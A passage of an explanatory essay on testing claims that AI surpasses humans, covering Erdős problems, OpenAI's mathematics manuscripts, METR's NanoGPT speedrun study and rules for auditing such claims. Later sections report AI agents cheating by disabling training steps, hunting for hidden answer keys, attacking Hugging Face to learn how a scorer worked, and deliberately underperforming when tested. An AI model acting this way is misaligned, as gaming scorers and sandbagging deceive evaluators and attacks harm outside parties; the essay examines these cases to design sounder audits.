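| 1 (the 1931 conjecture) | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 |

Publishing the failures is as useful as publishing the solutions, because nobody can calculate a success rate without both. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI successes "are announced and failures are not".

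The scores probably understate what the models can do, because a model may find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI reports that an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines proved a known result that was missing from Lean's library.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI. None of the models Epoch AI had evaluated had training data recent enough to include the solutions, but later models will.

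### What an unsolved problem shows about people

The choice of open problems favours the machine in the collective comparison, in which a system competes with people working together. All the world's mathematicians had a chance to solve these problems, but Bloom could choose only from those that people had failed to solve. People therefore start with a score of zero, and a system that solves just one problem is ahead and appears to have won. Humanity's Last Exam had the opposite bias, because it discarded questions that models could answer, which made the models look weak.

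How hard people had tried to solve a problem also matters. Suppose each specialist who spends a month on a problem has a 5% chance of solving it. The chance that it is still open is 90% after two specialists have tried, but only 0.6% after a hundred have. A long-open problem may therefore be easy but neglected. Bloom has said that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure, forgotten until his website popularised them, and had straightforward solutions.

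Some problems listed as "open" have already been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the site that lists the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

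Bloom's selection of 68 mostly avoids this weakness, because mathematicians have worked on most of them for decades. Test makers could also publish an estimate of past effort for every problem, such as the number of papers about it and any prize money offered. Solving a problem with fifty papers about it would then count for more than solving one with none.

### How far OpenAI's proofs have been checked

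On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI turned to harder evaluations after its existing mathematics benchmarks were saturated, and gave the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

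The model's success rate can't be found by dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9%. One group can contain several results, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

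About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the others may contain serious errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The very low error rate of three in 722 reflects only the errors found on the first day.

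Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person must check that this statement is what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but with a different argument from the paper's.

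A mismatch can also decide whether a problem counts as solved. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics. It showed the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who released it about a month later. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, says the committee mainly checked that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. It also rejects the claim that the material solves half of the official prize problem. That dispute is about which statement the prize requires, which a proof checker can't settle.

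The release is also hard to use as a comparison with people because some of its questions may be new. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, and suspect that the model posed them itself. If nobody had asked a question before, the model's answer doesn't show that it succeeded where people had failed.

### Models that examine each other

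Marro and colleagues make a virtue of model-written questions. In their protocol, two models take the parts of examiner and candidate:

1. The examiner writes a question and its own answer.
2. The candidate may object that the question is badly posed or the answer is wrong. If the objection holds, the question is dropped.
3. Otherwise the candidate answers, and the examiner either accepts the answer or points out a specific error.
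4. The two models debate the alleged error, with up to five turns each.
5. The other models vote on it. If they aren't unanimous, a person decides.

The person only has to answer a narrow question, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof, rather than judge the whole proof. An answer counts as correct if nobody has shown that it is wrong, so a mistake that no model finds will pass.

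Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it. Removing invalid questions left 1,897 results. The researchers fitted these with the same kind of formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but estimated a difficulty for each question instead of each benchmark. The fitted scores predicted 92% of the results they had set aside, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

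The ranking also agreed fairly well with results from three human-written mathematics contests, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because four of the eight models were far better than the other four. A ranking that separated these two groups but was random within each would have an average correlation of 0.76.

The test was nearly saturated among the four leading models. They answered each other's questions 528 times and lost only 19 times, with 15 of those losses on questions by GPT-5.2. A test of this kind has no fixed ceiling in principle, but its questions are only as hard as the models can make them.

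The researchers also wanted to know whether people could still judge disputes between systems much more capable than themselves. They couldn't test this directly, so they used weak models to judge strong ones. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, agreed with the human judges on 93% of the disputed claims. Rankings based on any one model's judgements were almost the same as those based on people's, with correlations of about 0.98 or more.

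However, only 61 claims reached human judges in the final run, so even a poor judge could hardly have changed the ranking. The human judges could also use language models, which may have narrowed the difference between the two sides. The larger problem is that about 1,200 answers counted as correct simply because the examiner accepted them. Having mathematicians check a hundred of these in full would show how many mistakes both models missed.

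### An exam for humanity

12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI*, an essay from February 2026, proposes having an AI write a test for people. A superintelligence would have to produce questions that no human expert can answer, even with search engines and other AI models, along with a correct answer key that people can easily verify.

In the essay, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each attempted the task. Gemini asked people to guess a 20-word sentence it had invented, given the first letter of each word and two numerical totals. Claude listed ten words that supposedly followed a secret rule, then found that the first word broke the rule it had stated. Both tried to make the problem hard by keeping something secret, which takes no intelligence, since anyone can pick a random number and ask others to guess it.

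The writer therefore required the AI to be able to solve its own test without the answer key. A commenter suggested that a different AI or a fresh copy of the same one should be able to solve it. These conditions exclude riddles based on a secret, but the test still depends on showing that no person could answer. A few experts failing over a weekend wouldn't show that, and the longer the experts get, the more the test resembles a set of open problems.

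### Improving something without limit

A tester can also set a task on which results can keep improving, at least for now. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Entries can be ranked by time without knowing the fastest time possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

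METR (2026) used the contest to compare people with AI agents by cost. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it people do. The expenditure horizon takes every gain into account, while METR's time horizon is based on whether a model completes or fails each task.

To estimate the human effort required, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and used an AI model to assess the work behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

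Suppose an agent gains a total of 1% after spending $1,000, 1.2% after $3,000 and 1.3% after $5,000, while people would gain 0.4%, 1.2% and 2% for the same amounts. The agent leads at first, but its gains slow and people match it at $3,000, so its expenditure horizon is $3,000.

The real results were similar. METR started its agents from a record set in March 2026 and spent more than $10,000, but estimated horizons of only $0 to about $3,000. The total human effort in the contest was worth an estimated $250,000. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to improve, but they had only picked lucky runs, and the gains disappeared when METR remeasured them. The Decoder reports that the models sometimes cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

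These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what a gain costs people. If a 1% gain really cost $5,000, the horizon in the example would rise from $3,000 to at least $6,500. METR says its figure could be much too high or too low. It also doesn't know whether AI companies train their models on this contest, and it didn't test the stronger models that came out that summer.

The measure does offer a clear pass mark, which is that the agent stays ahead of people at every budget. The two curves would then never cross, and there would be no horizon. The agent could still be winning because it is cheap, though. A budget of $1,000 buys less than seven hours of an engineer's time, so a tester should also compare the best result each side can reach with no spending limit.

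### Novel and learnable

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a criterion that needs no score in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended if an observer continues to find its products both novel and learnable. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's Tth product after studying the first t.

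- Novelty means that for any fixed t, there is always a later product that the observer predicts less well.
- Learnability means that for any fixed T, the error falls as t increases.

A program that recites multiplication tables soon stops being novel. Random noise can't be predicted even after study, so it isn't learnable. Hughes and colleagues cite the Go program AlphaGo as a system that meets both criteria within a narrow field, because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that they could learn from.

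By this standard, it matters both whether OpenAI's proofs are correct and whether people can understand them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop", according to Infobae. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as unsure whether anyone understands the model's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, although the result made his own work easier. To check learnability, a tester could have mathematicians study some of the proofs and see whether they get better at predicting how the others work.

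The criterion depends on the observer, since a specialist may learn from a proof that looks like noise to a student. Passing it also doesn't show that a system outperforms anyone, because a productive human mathematician would pass too. A system could also fail because it is so far beyond its observers that they can learn nothing from it.

### Which of these tests still include people

Marro and colleagues' protocol ranks machines but not people, who take part only as judges. It could easily include mathematicians by having them answer the 44 questions written by GPT-5.2, the only ones that were very difficult for the other leading models. The same formula would then place them on the scale. The open-endedness criterion has no human competitor either, and renewed benchmarks compare machines with people only as long as someone keeps testing people on the new questions.

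The expenditure horizon measures people and AI directly, in the same unit. In July 2026 people were still ahead once the budget passed a few thousand dollars, though only on one task and against models that are no longer the best.

Open problems compare a system with everyone who has tried them, which makes them the only test here that approaches a comparison with all of humanity. But the two sides worked under very different conditions. At $150 an hour, the $220,000 spent on Astra's attempts would pay for almost 1,500 hours of a mathematician's time, and nobody offered specialists that money to work on the same 68 problems. Still, it seems unlikely that another 1,500 hours would have settled the 1931 conjecture, which had already been open for 95 years. A fairer contest would start with a new list of open problems, give both sides equal budgets from the same day, and publish every failure.

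## Auditing a claim that AI exceeds every human

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released four months later and found that it solved about 10%. Both figures may be right, since the two tests used different sets of problems, and Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a better harness or more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation found a similar gap on ARC-AGI-1. The o3 that OpenAI previewed in December scored 76% at its lower computing setting, while the o3 released to customers scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that they were different models.

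Nobody could have worked this out from the first announcement. An auditor needs to be able to check such details before people repeat a claim that AI exceeds every human.

### What an auditor has to see

The auditor needs access to

- the wording of the claim, fixed before anyone runs the test
- a record of everybody who has had the items or the answer key
- the exact version of the system, and its harness
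- every person's answers, and how the testers recruited, paid and instructed them
- every run, including those that crashed or that somebody abandoned
- the marking rules, and how often the markers agreed.

The public also needs to know who pays the auditor and who can stop the auditor from publishing.

Settling the wording of the claim includes stating what would prove it wrong. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to give such conditions for their conclusions about a model and to say whether they registered those conditions in advance. They also want reports to describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If some details are too sensitive to publish, they recommend that the developer show them to an independent third party, which then adds its own statement to the report.

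The auditor should register the whole system, not just the model. Burnell and colleagues expect that isolating a model from its tools and other components will become less and less practical, partly because companies often don't disclose how their systems work.

Unreported runs can distort a result more than a wrong answer key. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of beating all the human entrants in any one run. If its developer runs it 20 times and shows the auditor only the best result, the auditor has an 88% chance of seeing a win. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to fit a particular benchmark, which has the same effect.

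Test items can also leak from the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Attackers would try harder to steal a test that could decide a large contract.

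### ARC Prize and Epoch AI

For its verified scores, the ARC Prize Foundation runs the models itself and publishes the harness, the settings and the cost. This identifies the exact system tested and accounts for most of the runs that might otherwise go unreported. Keeping the test games secret is harder, because a commercial model runs on its company's servers. The company receives every semi-private game the model plays, and the foundation has to rely on the company's promise not to keep the data. The fully private games are safer because contest entries run without an internet connection.

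The foundation also wrote the games, recruited the players and chose which player's score counts as 100%. It changed which player it used within weeks of launching ARC-AGI-3, when it already had scores. There is no sign that it meant to favour anybody, and the best systems were scoring below 1% at the time. But if a system had scored close to the human reference, the change could have decided whether it beat that reference.

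OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to answers. Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing the funding. It did so on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score. In January 2025, several mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, called the lack of transparency a mistake and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions it had.

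An auditor can't check a developer's verbal promise not to train on a test. Even a developer who keeps that promise can gain from the test, for example by trying ten versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

Epoch AI's main safeguard is the set of problems it has held back from OpenAI. Epoch can compare a model's score on those problems with its score on the ones OpenAI has. On a test as small as Tier 4, this comparison could expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it would miss one that had gained ten points.

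### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This is different from claiming that AI outperforms every human, but few outside evaluators have had so much access to a company's evidence. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

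METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, but not what the material was. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged the public must therefore rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

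METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) points out that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. According to Brinsa (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

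Someone who chose the analysis after seeing the data could therefore report either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. A comparison with people involves just as many choices, such as how to weight the tasks or which participants to exclude. Fixing the wording of the claim in advance helps little unless the tester also fixes the calculation.

Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from Anthropic's records and interviews. An auditor in that position can check whether the company analysed its scores correctly, but can't confirm that the scores were obtained under the stated conditions.

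Access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

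"Less than two" was a defensible description of 1.97, but "about two" would have been more informative. A superiority claim can mislead in the same way if a system leads the best person by less than the margin of error, so the claim should specify what to report in that case.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

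That argument is reasonable for training methods, although outsiders can't tell whether it applies to every redaction. It would not justify much secrecy in a comparison with people, because the participants' answers, the system's answers and the marks reveal very little about how a company built its model. An auditor could insist on publishing all of them once the test is over and the items won't be reused.

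### Who chooses the auditor

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to a separate arrangement with METR on different terms. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

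Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier. A result can therefore be called "independently evaluated" even if the company could have suppressed it. If evaluators need permission to publish, the public will tend to see the favourable results, even if everything published is true.

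Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them. Regardless of who funds it, an evaluator that will need a company's cooperation again has a reason to be lenient.

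METR's record offers some reassurance that it does not soften its criticism to keep its access. In May 2026, it published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Its criticisms included the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether the evaluators are competent and tough enough without relying only on their record. She also thinks AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. The claim that an AI is "smarter than any human" is also too imprecise to test, and giving auditors more access cannot fix that.

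### When the system recognises the test

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The readings were accurate, but they didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road. AI systems can cause a similar problem without anybody intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use, though not as reliably as people could.

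Human participants always know they are being tested, so an AI system's awareness of a test matters only if it changes how the system behaves. Some systems have looked for the scorer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it tried to find hidden answers in METR's tests. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of hacking skills, and METR's investigation concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. In other experiments, models have deliberately done worse than they could.

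A system may score high because it found the answers instead of working them out, or low because it held back. An auditor can limit the first problem by keeping the answer key and the grading process out of the system's reach and by reading the records of each run. Holding back is harder to address because the wrong answer looks the same as one from a system that couldn't answer correctly.

A single reliable loss usually refutes the claim that a system beats everyone, but this rule is weaker if the system might be holding back. Its loss to Ruth on task 1 then refutes "the system beats everyone", but not "the system could beat everyone if it tried". A tester should write the claim about what the system does under stated conditions. Low scores alone can't show that a system is too weak to be dangerous, because it might score higher if it tried.

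### When money or reputation depends on the answer

The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI gave an expert panel the job of verifying AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and some of its rights to OpenAI's research depended on the panel's verdict. The companies' announcement neither named the experts nor defined AGI. The clause requiring the panel to "verify" AGI was therefore the one most likely to lead to a lawsuit, because the experts would have had to settle on a definition first.

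The companies revised their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. These payments were the largest sum that had depended on the panel's verdict. Replacing an undefined achievement with a date was probably the easiest way to avoid a dispute.

Metaculus has a much more detailed standard for its question about when the first general AI system will arrive. A single system must

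- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic parts
- score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

The word most open to dispute is "unified". Metaculus requires one integrated system and excludes a collection of specialised parts. Current products often combine a model with tools and calls to other models, and outsiders can't always see where one part ends. Two forecasters could agree that a product built the car and passed the exams, but disagree about whether it counts as one system.

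The MMLU requirement has a worse fault, though it seems safer because it is only a number. More than half of the virology questions that Gema and colleagues examined contained errors. If the answer key marks the right answer wrong on more than a quarter of the virology questions, a system that knows all of virology will fail, while one that has memorised the key can pass.

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The loser's side pays a charity of the winner's choice, and the stakes total $20,000. Three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Its median rank for humanness must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

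GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games doesn't settle this bet, because its two-hour interviews give a judge far more chances to catch a machine. The clause most likely to cause trouble lets a committee of three pick the judges and the human participants. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, hold two of its seats. Judges who know the usual weaknesses of language models would make the test much harder, and dull human participants would make it easier. With only three people as the human baseline, one poor choice could change the result.

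Neither the Metaculus question nor the bet requires a system to beat the best people at anything, so testing whether AI can do that needs different rules.

### A specimen protocol

This protocol is for auditing the limited claim that one AI system beats every entrant at 20 named cognitive tasks, such as reading a timetable, retelling a story a day later or finding the flaw in an argument. The last column marks which parts of the protocol could also be used to audit the broader claim that AI beats every human at everything.

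| Part | Rule | Usable for "every human at everything"? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The registered system beats every entrant at each of the 20 tasks. Failing to win one task refutes the claim. | Yes, as wording |
| Tasks | Outside experts choose the tasks and publish sample items six months ahead. Each task has two rounds of 200 new items. | No: "everything" has no complete list |
| Entry | Any adult may enter alone and free of charge, at a supervised centre, and may practise against the system for six months. | No: the best person may not enter |
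| Final | The top five people in each task reach the final, along with anyone else who came within 7 points of the system. | No: it ranks only entrants |
| Prize | Finalists get $5,000 each. People who outscore the system in a final share $100,000 for that task. | No: some skills earn far more |
| Time | Both sides have six hours per round. | No: some tasks take years |
| Tools | Both sides may use notes, a calculator and a code interpreter. Neither has internet access, and people may not use AI. | Partly: many jobs need other tools |
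| System | The auditor keeps one version and harness on machines that the developer can't reach, and publishes the cost. | Yes |
| Margin | The system must lead every finalist by at least 7 percentage points. | No: some tasks always end in a tie |
| Marking | Two markers who don't know whose answer they are reading must agree, or a third decides. Either side may challenge the key before seeing any scores. | No: some tasks have no agreed right answer |
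| Runs | The system gets one run per round. If it tries to reach the key or the scorer, it loses the task. | Yes |
| Auditor | A body that neither the developer nor the entrants chose holds the items and publishes all answers without anyone's approval. | Yes |

The margin of 7 points is 14 items out of 200. Suppose a finalist is as good as the system, and only one of them is right on 30% of the items. The difference between their scores then varies by chance with a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7 items, and the system's chance of leading by 14 or more is slightly less than 5%. Adding tasks doesn't increase the risk of an undeserved win, because the system has to win all of them.

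Requiring the system to win all 20 finals by at least 7 points makes a deserved win less likely. If the system is truly 15 points better than its closest rival in every task, it has about a 99% chance of winning each final by that margin, but only about an 80% chance of doing so in all 20. The items also have to be hard. If a finalist scores above 93%, even a perfect system can't lead by 7 points, and the claim fails.

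If 3,000 people enter and the system wins every final, its developer can claim that this version of the system beat all 3,000 entrants at each of the 20 tasks under the published conditions. The developer should not claim that nobody alive could have beaten the system, or that it would win a twenty-first task.
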